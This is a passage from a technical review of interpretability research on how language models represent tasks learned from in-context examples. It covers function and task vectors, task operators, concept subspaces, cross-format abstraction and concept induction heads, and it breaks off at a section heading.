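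$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights are the same for a whole batch of prompts, so $w_3$ measures how much the third position contributes in general, not how useful a particular example is. With 3, 5 or 10 examples, the fitted and real vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. Adding the fitted vector to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. A smaller check with 20 examples on two tasks gave similar results.

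Some of this additivity follows from how attention works. A head's output is a weighted average of values from different positions, so it should be close to a weighted sum of what the head produces from each example separately. The experiment also shows that one fixed set of weights works across prompts, and that this holds for the sum of many heads in several layers.

Examples also influence each other before the heads combine them, because the tokens of each example can attend to earlier examples. Wang and colleagues call this contextualization. When they blocked attention between examples, the linear fit still held, but the weights changed. In ordinary prompts, the FV heads attend more to recent examples, and contextualization makes their attention more even. With ten examples, it moved the center of attention about half a position towards the start of the prompt.

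The effect is much larger when some examples are ambiguous. The pair "cut → cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", whereas "go → went" fits only the first. In past-tense prompts with three unambiguous examples out of ten, those three got 32% of the FV heads' attention to examples when the examples could not exchange information, which is close to their 30% share of the examples. When the examples could exchange information, the three got 61%.

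Contextualization could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend (through queries and keys) or what they move (through values). Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from either the intact run (1) or the blocked run (0), did the same for the values, and measured the zero-shot accuracy F of all four resulting vectors. The contribution of the queries and keys is their average gain:

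$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The first number in each bracket refers to queries and keys and the second to values. Suppose accuracy is 30% with both blocked, 50% with only the queries and keys intact, 35% with only the values intact, and 60% with everything intact. Then the queries and keys contribute 22.5 of the 30 points gained and the values 7.5. In the real measurements, the queries and keys usually contributed more, and their effect was more consistently positive. Changes to the values helped in some cases and hurt in others.

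Most mathematical models of in-context learning assume that a head attends to examples whose inputs resemble the query. The FV heads instead attended to examples that identify the task. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced for invented labels depends on the query, since its later heads attend to labels whose class matches the query's. These findings can both be right, because the rule "give the past tense" is the same for every verb, while the choice between "foo" and "bar" depends on the sentence to be labeled.

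### Where in the prompt the vector appears

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the task vector appears only at certain tokens, rather than building up steadily as the prompt adds examples. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer.

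The researchers saved the hidden state at each of these formatting tokens and used it to overwrite the state at the same token in a zero-shot prompt. Overwriting the state at the colon just before the answer restored performance on the task. In most tasks, overwriting the states at the other formatting tokens restored almost none of it, however many examples preceded them.

A linear classifier, however, could use any of these tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. It was nearly perfect once the prompt had included one full example. It also did well on tasks that share a vocabulary, which suggests that it wasn't only detecting words such as country names. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, while a state that can make the model do the task appears mainly where an answer is due. Li and colleagues call the second kind of representation "just-in-time".

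The separation is incomplete, because copying the hidden state from the colon after Q to the colon before the answer partly restored the task. Some of the failures at other tokens therefore come from where the state was inserted rather than what it contained.

The vectors improve from one answer colon to the next. As the number of examples rose to 32, accuracy with the vector kept pace with ordinary few-shot accuracy in 12 of the 14 tasks. In the Gemma models, vectors from different prompts for the same task also tended to become more alike, as if each were a less noisy estimate of the task. In some Qwen3 models they tended to become less alike, although the main results still held.

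### Where one vector fails

The two exceptions among the 14 tasks were counting how many words in a list of three were colors and how many were fruits. In all three Gemma models, a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, even though the models had improved with more examples. Counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and Li and colleagues suggest that one hidden state may not capture this process or may be unable to restart it.

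A single task vector may also be insufficient when an answer has several parts. When the first word of the answer called for one task and the second for another, the vector at the colon supported only the first task. A vector for the second task appeared at the comma before the second word. When the whole answer repeated one task, a single vector was sometimes enough.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason for a further limit. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts as a single example, made by blending the real ones. Their analysis covers simplified transformers that use linear attention (without softmax) and learn to infer a matrix W from pairs of vectors with y = Wx. If a separator stands between x and y, as the arrow does in a prompt, training can lead the first layer to write the same weighted sum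 of inputs and outputs at the separator:

$$x_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

A single attention layer estimates W from separate examples as $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, up to a constant. A zero-shot prompt with the task vector inserted contains only the blended pair, so the estimate becomes $y_{\mathrm{tv}} x_{\mathrm{tv}}^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of $y_{\mathrm{tv}}$.

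A rank-one matrix cannot swap two vectors unless they are equal or opposite. Suppose it turns x into y and y into x. Its outputs all lie on one line through the origin, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix to y then gives c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1.

Swapping the case of letters is a simple illustration. Write lowercase as (1, 0) and uppercase as (0, 1), ignoring which letter it is, and take the examples "a → A" and "B → b". Kept separate, they give

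$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns lowercase into uppercase and uppercase into lowercase. If the model blends the examples equally, the input and the output both become (½, ½), and the estimate is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

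For the query "D", which is (0, 1), the result is (¼, ¼), which weights both cases equally because the blend no longer contains the information about which input went with which output.

Dong and colleagues tested such two-way mappings in Llama 7B with ten examples. Each cell gives accuracy with the examples in the prompt, then with the task vector.

| Mapping | First to second | Second to first | Both directions mixed |
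|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Present, "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular, plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English, Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English, French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Present, past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |

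The first row is the clearest case. The vector worked in either direction alone, but when the directions were mixed, the model gave the right letter but often in the wrong case. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the model got only about half of the mixed queries right even with the examples in the prompt.

The antonym task also maps words in both directions, yet the vector reached 73% on it, compared with 83% for the examples. Dong and colleagues explain that the theory permits this when the paired words have opposite vectors. The explanation is reasonable, but the theory does not predict which pairs a real model represents as opposites. If uppercase and lowercase were opposite directions in the hidden state, a single vector could swap them too.

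The conjecture also needs some qualification in larger models. A task vector performed like one example in the simplified transformers, but in Llama 13B it did considerably better than one real example on grammatical and similar word tasks (85% against 56%), so a blend of ten examples can work better than any single one. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors also form in small transformers trained from scratch, though they are noisy there.

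If one vector amounts to only one example, inserting several should help. Dong and colleagues kept some examples in the prompt and overwrote the hidden state at every arrow with a different task vector. Accuracy improved as predicted, but only slightly. With four examples, accuracy on two-way mappings was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow.

### Learned vectors

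When an extracted vector fails, the cause may be the method of extraction and not the capacity of a single vector. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, separated the two by training the vector directly. They froze the model, added a vector θ to the hidden state of zero-shot prompts, and adjusted θ by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

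where y is the correct answer to query x. In Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged accuracy over seven tasks, including antonyms, capitals and sentiment classification. A learned vector added at the middle layer reached 83.5%. Vectors extracted in the manner of Hendel and colleagues and of Todd and colleagues reached 37.8% and 37.3%, and eight examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80%.

One vector at one position can therefore be enough for these tasks, but extraction often fails to find it. The tasks did not include case swapping or the other mappings on which extracted vectors failed, so the rank-one limit has not been tested for learned vectors. Training a vector on correct answers is closer to fine-tuning than to in-context learning, and a vector that works may not resemble anything the model computes from examples.

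Learned vectors provide a way to study how the later layers use a task vector. Yang and colleagues found that the vector's effect passes mainly through the attention heads' values, and that a linear map approximates the combined effect of the remaining layers well. Vectors trained for an early layer correspond to irrelevant words when converted directly to tokens, but the later layers rotate them towards the answer labels. Vectors trained for a late layer already point towards the labels, and the remaining layers mostly change their length. Learned vectors still work in late layers, where function vectors have almost no effect, because they can promote the possible answers directly.

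A vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second task with the same labels, "true" and "false", but close to zero on the other tasks. Such a vector learns, in part, which answers are allowed.

### Task operators

Xiong and colleagues replace the fixed vector with an operation whose result depends on the query. In a few-shot prompt, each head divides its attention between the examples and everything else. Let w be the share that goes to everything else, u′ the output the head would have if it could not attend to the examples, and b the part of its output that comes from the examples. Then the head's actual output is

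$$u = w\,u' + b$$

This equation is exact. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, then w = 0.3, and the examples shrink the head's usual output to 30% and add b. The researchers average w and b over sample queries for the task, which makes the equation approximate, and then apply the averages to new queries without examples. The averages for all heads make up the task operator. For each head, it adds the same b for every new query, after multiplying the head's output for that query by w.

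These are the accuracies in Qwen3-8B with eight examples. All the queries in the last three columns came without examples.

| Task | Examples in prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 68.8% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% |
| Uppercase | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Reverse a sequence | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Remove duplicates | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
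| School math problems | 90.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Fixed vectors did badly at reversing sequences in all four models tested. Results for removing duplicates were less uniform, with the function vector scoring 57%.

The operator's advantage comes from where it acts as well as from its dependence on the query. It acts at every layer and position, including the answer tokens as the model generates them, whereas the older vectors act at one or a few places. In Qwen3-4B, the full operator reversed 39.1% of sequences correctly. Applying it only at the fixed formatting tokens reduced this to 7.8%. For tasks of this kind, the effect of the examples seems to be spread over many positions, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for counting and multi-part answers.

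*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) presents a simpler query-dependent method. It uses regression to fit a matrix that predicts, from the final hidden state without examples, how examples would change that state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 75.5% on eight classification tasks, compared with 70.8% for the best fixed vector and 82.7% for 30 examples in the prompt. It is a good way to avoid long prompts, but it reveals little about how the model uses examples, because it changes the output of the last layer and no later layers are left to apply a task.

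### Concept subspaces

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and a task may need only a few of them. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear model in which related tasks differ along only r of d directions, with r much smaller than d. The examples then have to determine only r numbers, and the main part of the estimation error grows with r instead of d.

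They looked for such directions in Llama 3 8B using 12-shot prompts for 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. They found the directions in which the hidden state at layer 30 varies most closely with the target output, and kept enough to cover 98% of this shared variation. In their main run, this took 73 of the 4,096 dimensions.

The test was activation patching restricted to this subspace. If P projects a vector onto the 73 dimensions, the patched state is

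$$\tilde r = r_{\mathrm{corrupted}} + P\,(r_{\mathrm{clean}} - r_{\mathrm{corrupted}})$$

Accuracy was 66.0% on clean prompts and 40.0% on corrupted ones, such as those with shuffled labels. Patching the 73 dimensions raised accuracy on corrupted prompts to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap, while patching the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. In a separate experiment, inserting the subspace's contents from a prompt for another relation made the model switch to that relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size.

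These results show that a small part of the hidden state carries most of the recoverable effect, but they don't show that this part represents the task. The clean and corrupted prompts contain the same query, and by layer 30 of 32, the clean hidden state may already hold the answer. Tang and colleagues also chose their directions by how closely they vary with the target output. Hendel and colleagues avoided confusing the task with the answer by using the dummy query. A similar control at a middle layer would show whether the 73 dimensions carry a rule that works for new queries or mainly the answer to the current one.

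## How abstract the task representations are

A function vector for antonyms might represent "give the opposite" in general, or something narrower, such as "after a colon, write the English opposite of the last word". Either would make a model answer "late" to "early". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers extract vectors from prompts that present one task in different languages, formats or wordings. If the representation is abstract, it should stay the same across these prompts (invariance). A vector from one kind of prompt should also trigger the task in another (a causal effect), though a vector can have either property without the other.

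### New examples and new wording

The smallest change to a prompt is a new set of examples. Hendel and colleagues plotted 50 task vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each computed from different examples and a different dummy query. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, but all the prompts had the same format.

Nadaf used eight differently worded templates for each of the 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" for antonyms, and tested the vector from each template on the other seven. In the Llama base model, accuracy on antonyms was 74% both on the original template and on the others. Accuracy fell most in English–Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. Moving a vector to a different style of template, for example from a question to a function call, reduced accuracy no more than moving it to another template of the same style.

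Transfer could work even when the two templates' vectors were dissimilar. Differences between tasks explained 40–58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and the cosine similarity between the vectors explained at most another 1.1%.

This test is weaker than it looks because every template names its task. A prompt that reads "antonym(early) =" already specifies the task, so the vector may only have to make the model perform it. Consistent with this, the vectors worked best on tasks the models could already do fairly well without examples.

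*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports similar stability for instructions. It fits a transformation to the change in a model's hidden states when the prompt asks a different question about the same text. In Llama 3 8B, a transformation fitted to "What emotion does this text express?" described the changes produced by three paraphrases about equally well, except in the earliest layers. In a model that also processes images, the agreement appeared mainly in deeper layers.

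### Translation vectors across languages

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested whether an English–French vector represents French in particular or translation in general. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, which have 2 to 3 billion parameters. They extracted function vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs and added each one to zero-shot prompts, scaled to the length of the hidden state h:

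$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

They then checked where the correct translation ranked among all next tokens for 120 new English words translated into ten languages. On average, the vectors raised its rank in all ten, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Gemma, for example, the probability of the Italian "parola" as a translation of "password" rose by 11 percentage points, the Spanish "contraseña" by 3, and the Russian word by a little under 1.

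Of the ten highest-scoring heads for each translation direction, eight were also common to all directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya.

An ablation supports the same conclusion. Laiyk and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the residual stream:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

After the ablation, correct translations ranked lower, both in the language the vector came from and in others. Accuracy on general benchmarks, such as science questions and commonsense reasoning, changed by no more than one or two points, so general damage to the models does not explain the lower rankings.

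A token's rank can improve a great deal without the model producing it, as when it rises from 10,000th place to 5,000th. The largest gains were in the languages whose correct tokens started lowest. The results show that the vector raises the rank of correct translations in many languages, but not that it makes a model translate accurately into all of them.

Another, narrower explanation is that the vector may make the model answer in some language other than English, while the word's meaning comes from a language-independent representation. Either way, most of what the vector carries is not specific to French, though some of it may be, since Todd and colleagues' English–French vector made GPT-J continue a whole sentence in French.

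Translation is an unusual test case because the target language is part of the task. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer on emotion recognition, which has no target language. Function vectors for this task improved zero-shot performance in other languages, though they reproduced only part of the benefit of in-context examples.

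### Concept vectors

The strongest evidence against abstraction comes from changing the prompt format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on seven relations, including cause and effect, antonyms and synonyms. Each relation was presented in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format.

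Function vectors for the same relation had a cosine similarity close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90. The multiple-choice vectors still grouped together when Opiełka and colleagues changed those prompts to require a word instead of a letter, which suggests that the type of answer was not the only cause of the difference. A change of language alone matters less. An earlier version of the work, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found that vectors from open-ended prompts cluster by relation in both languages.

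Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do represent the relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity $S_{pq}$ between its outputs on every pair of prompts p and q. They set $D_{pq}$ to 1 if the two prompts used the same relation and to 0 otherwise, whatever their formats. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{concept score} = \rho(S, D)$$

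A head scores highly if its outputs for "hot → cold" are similar to its outputs for a multiple-choice question about opposites, but different from its outputs for synonyms. A concept vector is the sum of the top few heads' outputs.

These are mostly different heads from the FV heads, although they are in similar layers. The top five of each kind had no heads in common in any of the four models. The two kinds overlap more further down the ranking. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 of each kind had 28 heads in common, compared with about ten expected by chance.

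To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers used prompts that contain three examples of one relation, then two English–French translations, then a query. The model normally continues translating. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

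| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French examples | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the multiple-choice answers in the source prompts began with a bracket. The function vector therefore carried the format along with the relation, while the concept vector carried mainly the relation. In prompts with Spanish antonyms, a concept vector from English examples promoted the Spanish antonym rather than the English one.

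Across all relations, function vectors had larger effects when the format of the source examples matched the new prompt, and concept vectors had more consistent effects when it did not. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish examples promoted French translations almost as much as those from French examples. The vectors seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language, which fits the results of Laiyk and colleagues.

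### A causal effect without invariance

FV heads seem to have at least partly the same function across formats, even though their vectors are nearly orthogonal. Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts in another, which again identified FV heads and none of the top concept heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching the best single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts restored 23 percentage points of probability. Patching in the opposite direction restored only 2 points.

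Two nearly orthogonal vectors can have the same effect if the later layers respond to both. They may also share a part that barely raises their cosine similarity. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, which are orthogonal. If two different relations in the same format have a similarity of 0.90, the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length. The same relation in two formats would then have a similarity of only 0.10, even if its relation part were identical in both. This suggests that nearly orthogonal vectors could still share a small abstract task representation that a linear method could find across formats, although Opiełka and colleagues argue that near-orthogonality rules this out.

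Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, and patching single heads did not identify the concept heads as important. Concept vectors can strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, but they don't seem able to make the model start the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect the relation that FV heads then carry out, or that they may belong to a separate backup mechanism.

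Later evidence shows that removing many concept heads does lower accuracy. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters abstract patterns to complete, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They set heads' outputs to zero in order of their scores and compared the effect with that of removing random heads. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads, and removing concept heads lowered it by up to 21 points more. Removing either kind did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. Zeroing up to 30% of a model's heads is a crude intervention, but the result counts against the idea that concept heads only hold information that the rest of the model doesn't use.

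### Instructions and examples

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task but share almost no words. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they corrupted the instruction prompts by replacing the instruction with irrelevant text of similar probability or with an instruction for another task.

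The instruction vectors worked, raising zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But most of the top heads differed between kinds of prompt. Of the top 20 for each kind, only seven were shared in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. That is still far more overlap than chance, which would give fewer than one shared head.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other kind. Heads selected with instructions usually worked better with example prompts than heads selected with examples did with instructions. The heads that follow instructions therefore seem to play some part in learning from examples, and a larger part than the heads that learn from examples play in following instructions.

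Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which might mean they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so at least part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. The heads may also differ partly because they were scored on different kinds of prompts. Davidson and colleagues scored example heads on prompts with shuffled labels, which still show the answer format, and instruction heads on prompts without examples.

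In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion by choosing heads differently. They converted each head's output to tokens and looked for words that describe the task. For example, one head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker, whether the prompt uses instructions or examples. They call heads of this kind lexical task heads. Instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks.

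Patching the heads' average outputs into zero-shot prompts improved performance by similar amounts whether those outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task did not help. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so on some tasks they are only a small part of the mechanism. The criterion for identifying these heads is also loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten tokens describes the task in at least 10% of prompts. The method also misses any head whose output doesn't translate into words.

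These findings are compatible with those of Davidson and colleagues, because heads that name a task need not have the largest causal effect. They also suggest why wording matters even if part of the representation is shared. Accuracy on antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Lexical task heads had stronger outputs on successful prompts, and amplifying them fixed some failures. A prompt may therefore fail because its wording activates the shared representation too weakly.

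### Output format and negation

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, argue that models represent an output template and not an abstract task, which is the strongest claim for dependence on format. In Llama 3.2 3B, they overwrote the hidden states at all the output tokens of the examples with averages from another task. This switched the model from repeating words to writing them in capitals 94% of the time. But it never worked between versions of the capitals task with and without a period after the answer, or between answering "5" and answering "five".

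The method may explain some of these failures, because it replaces hidden states position by position, and an added period shifts the positions. When Cheng and Zhang shuffled the positions in the capitals experiment, the success rate fell from 95% to 55%. Transfer between sentiment tasks with different labels ("positive" and "negative", or "good" and "bad") succeeded 95–100% of the time, so the representation doesn't consist of particular output words. Cheng and Zhang's main negative result was that overwriting one position never transferred a task. This doesn't contradict the earlier work on task vectors, because they tested the last example token and the start of the query, not the final token before the answer.

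Negation offers a harder test of format. To understand "I do not call customer service often", a reader has to recognize the negation word and know its scope, the part of the sentence that it affects. Someone who understands scope should be able to mark it in several ways. This is a case of systematicity, the ability to apply the same knowledge to new combinations and not only to familiar ones. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B with ten examples per prompt:

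| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

How well the models identified the scope of a negation depended heavily on the answer format. Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted function and task vectors and tested them on queries that the models had answered correctly when given examples. The vectors recovered about 90% of these answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B when the task was to find the negation word, but only 0–50% when it was to identify the scope.

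The vectors also did poorly when the answer was a single word, so long answers can't fully explain the failure. But a model has to work out the whole scope before it can name the scope's last word, and one vector may not be enough for this, as with the counting tasks. So a failed extraction doesn't prove that the model lacks an abstract representation of scope. Finding the negation word is weak evidence of understanding, because neither model beat the simple baseline.

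### Representations that models form but struggle to use

A representation can also have the right structure and still contribute little to the model's answer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied meanings that exist only within a prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave the model a list of the words visited on a random walk over it. Nothing in training connects "city" with "wing", so the model can learn their positions on the grid only from the walk.

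As the walk gets longer, the hidden states come to reflect the grid. One measure compares the distances between neighboring words with the distances between all words:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state for word i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. E falls as neighbors move closer together.

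The researchers then gave four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and asked them to apply it to a new word. The models reached about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid and mostly did worse on larger ones. They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, with some exceeding 75% on the small grid. This suggests that the rule was not the main obstacle. The models had encoded the grid's layout, but its structure was weaker in the hidden states of the rule examples than in those of the walk, and the models did not use it well in the new task.

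In a simpler test, the models only had to continue the walk. They did this reliably when the walk was in their own unfinished reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though the hidden states reflected the layout equally well in both cases. The models may not need the layout to succeed in the easier condition, because token induction heads could supply a valid next word.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the coordinates were listed.

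## Concept induction heads: copying word meanings

A function vector for French-to-English translation works for any word, so it can't contain the meaning of "cheval". To answer "horse", a model must also bring that meaning to the position where the answer is due. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified attention heads that do this and named them concept induction heads. (The "concept heads" of Opiełka and colleagues are different. They represent a relation, such as "opposite", while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a particular word or name.)

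### Words that span several tokens

A tokenizer may split "windowpane" into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". Token induction heads can still copy the word from earlier in the text, one token at a time, without representing what a windowpane is.

Translation is harder because "pommes de terre" may take four tokens and "potatoes" two, so the French tokens don't pair up with the English ones. The "p" at the start of "pommes" also has no meaning of its own for a head to copy. However, earlier studies had found that models tend to gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. For example, the hidden state at "ane", the last token of "windowpane", represents the whole word.

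Feucht and colleagues propose that models copy text by two parallel routes. Token induction heads copy the exact tokens, and concept induction heads copy a word's meaning from the end of the word. A model can use either route to copy an ordinary English word, but it can copy a nonsense string only with token induction heads and translate a word only with concept induction heads.

The proposal is based partly on a psychological theory of reading, in which people either sound out a word or recognize it whole. Some people with brain injuries lose the ability to sound words out but still understand them. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

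### Scoring the heads

The concept-copying score uses activation patching. Here is how it works for "windowpane":

1. The clean prompt has two lines. The first consists of random tokens, such as "blue run ly", followed by "window", "p" and "ane". The second repeats "blue run ly window" and stops.
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second line, but its first line contains different random tokens. It has no earlier "windowpane" to copy.
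3. The experimenter takes one head's output at the second "ly" in the clean run and inserts it at the same position in the corrupted run. The measurement is how much this raises the probability of "p" after "window".

The second line already contains "window", the token after "ly", so a head that copied only that token would do little to help the model predict "p". If "p" becomes more likely, the head's output probably also contained the rest of the word. Later layers can use that information because the "window" position can attend to the "ly" position.

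Write $c_1 \dots c_m$ for the tokens of a word or name c, $p_c$ for its clean prompt, $\tilde p_c$ for the corrupted one, and $\mathcal C$ for the whole set. The score of head h is the average gain in the probability of the second token:

$$\mathrm{Concept}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal C}\Big[P\big(c_2 \mid \tilde p_c,\; a_h := a_h(p_c)\big) - P\big(c_2 \mid \tilde p_c\big)\Big]$$

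Here $a_h$ is the head's output at the last random token of the second line. Suppose patching a head raises the probability of "p" from 0.0100 to 0.0112 for one name, and the probability of the second token from 0.0200 to 0.0204 for another. The head's score over these two cases is 0.0008.

The token-copying score replaces the word with a string of random tokens $r_1 \dots r_m$ from a set $\mathcal R$. It measures the probability of the first of them, at the position where the experimenter patches the head:

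$$\mathrm{Token}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal R}\Big[P\big(r_1 \mid \tilde p_r,\; a_h := a_h(p_r)\big) - P\big(r_1 \mid \tilde p_r\big)\Big]$$

Feucht and colleagues computed the concept score from 1,024 names and similar phrases, such as "Paul Chambers". The top concept head in Llama 2 7B scored only 0.0011, which means that patching it raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points. The next head scored about a tenth of that. The ranking is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the main evidence for concept induction heads comes from experiments that disable or patch many of them together.

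A head could also get a high concept score by copying the next few tokens as a list, without representing any meaning. To check this, the researchers measured how much each head promoted the second token of a random string. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. Some heads seem to copy short lists, but this doesn't account for most of the score.

### Where the heads are and where they attend

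The study covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. Few heads ranked near the top on both the concept and token scores, although there was more overlap in OLMo and Pythia than in the Llama models. Across all heads, the two scores were uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B and negatively correlated in the other three models.

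If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to the token where the model has gathered the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues tested this with a last-token matching score. The prompt again contains random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens without the name. The score is the average attention from the last random token, $x'_n$, to the last token of the name:

$$\mathrm{Last}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal C} A_h(x'_n, c_m)$$

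$A_h$ is the head's attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaled so that the weights sum to one. This discounts attention that adds almost nothing to the head's output, such as spare attention to the start of the prompt.

In Llama 2 7B, concept-copying scores correlated with attention to the last token (r = 0.44), and token-copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (r = 0.63). Both correlations were also significant in the other models. When the model was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane".

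Some heads did both. The third-ranked token head in Llama 2 7B also attended to "ane", and one of the top concept heads put as much as 20% of its attention on the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether token or word.

### Disabling each route

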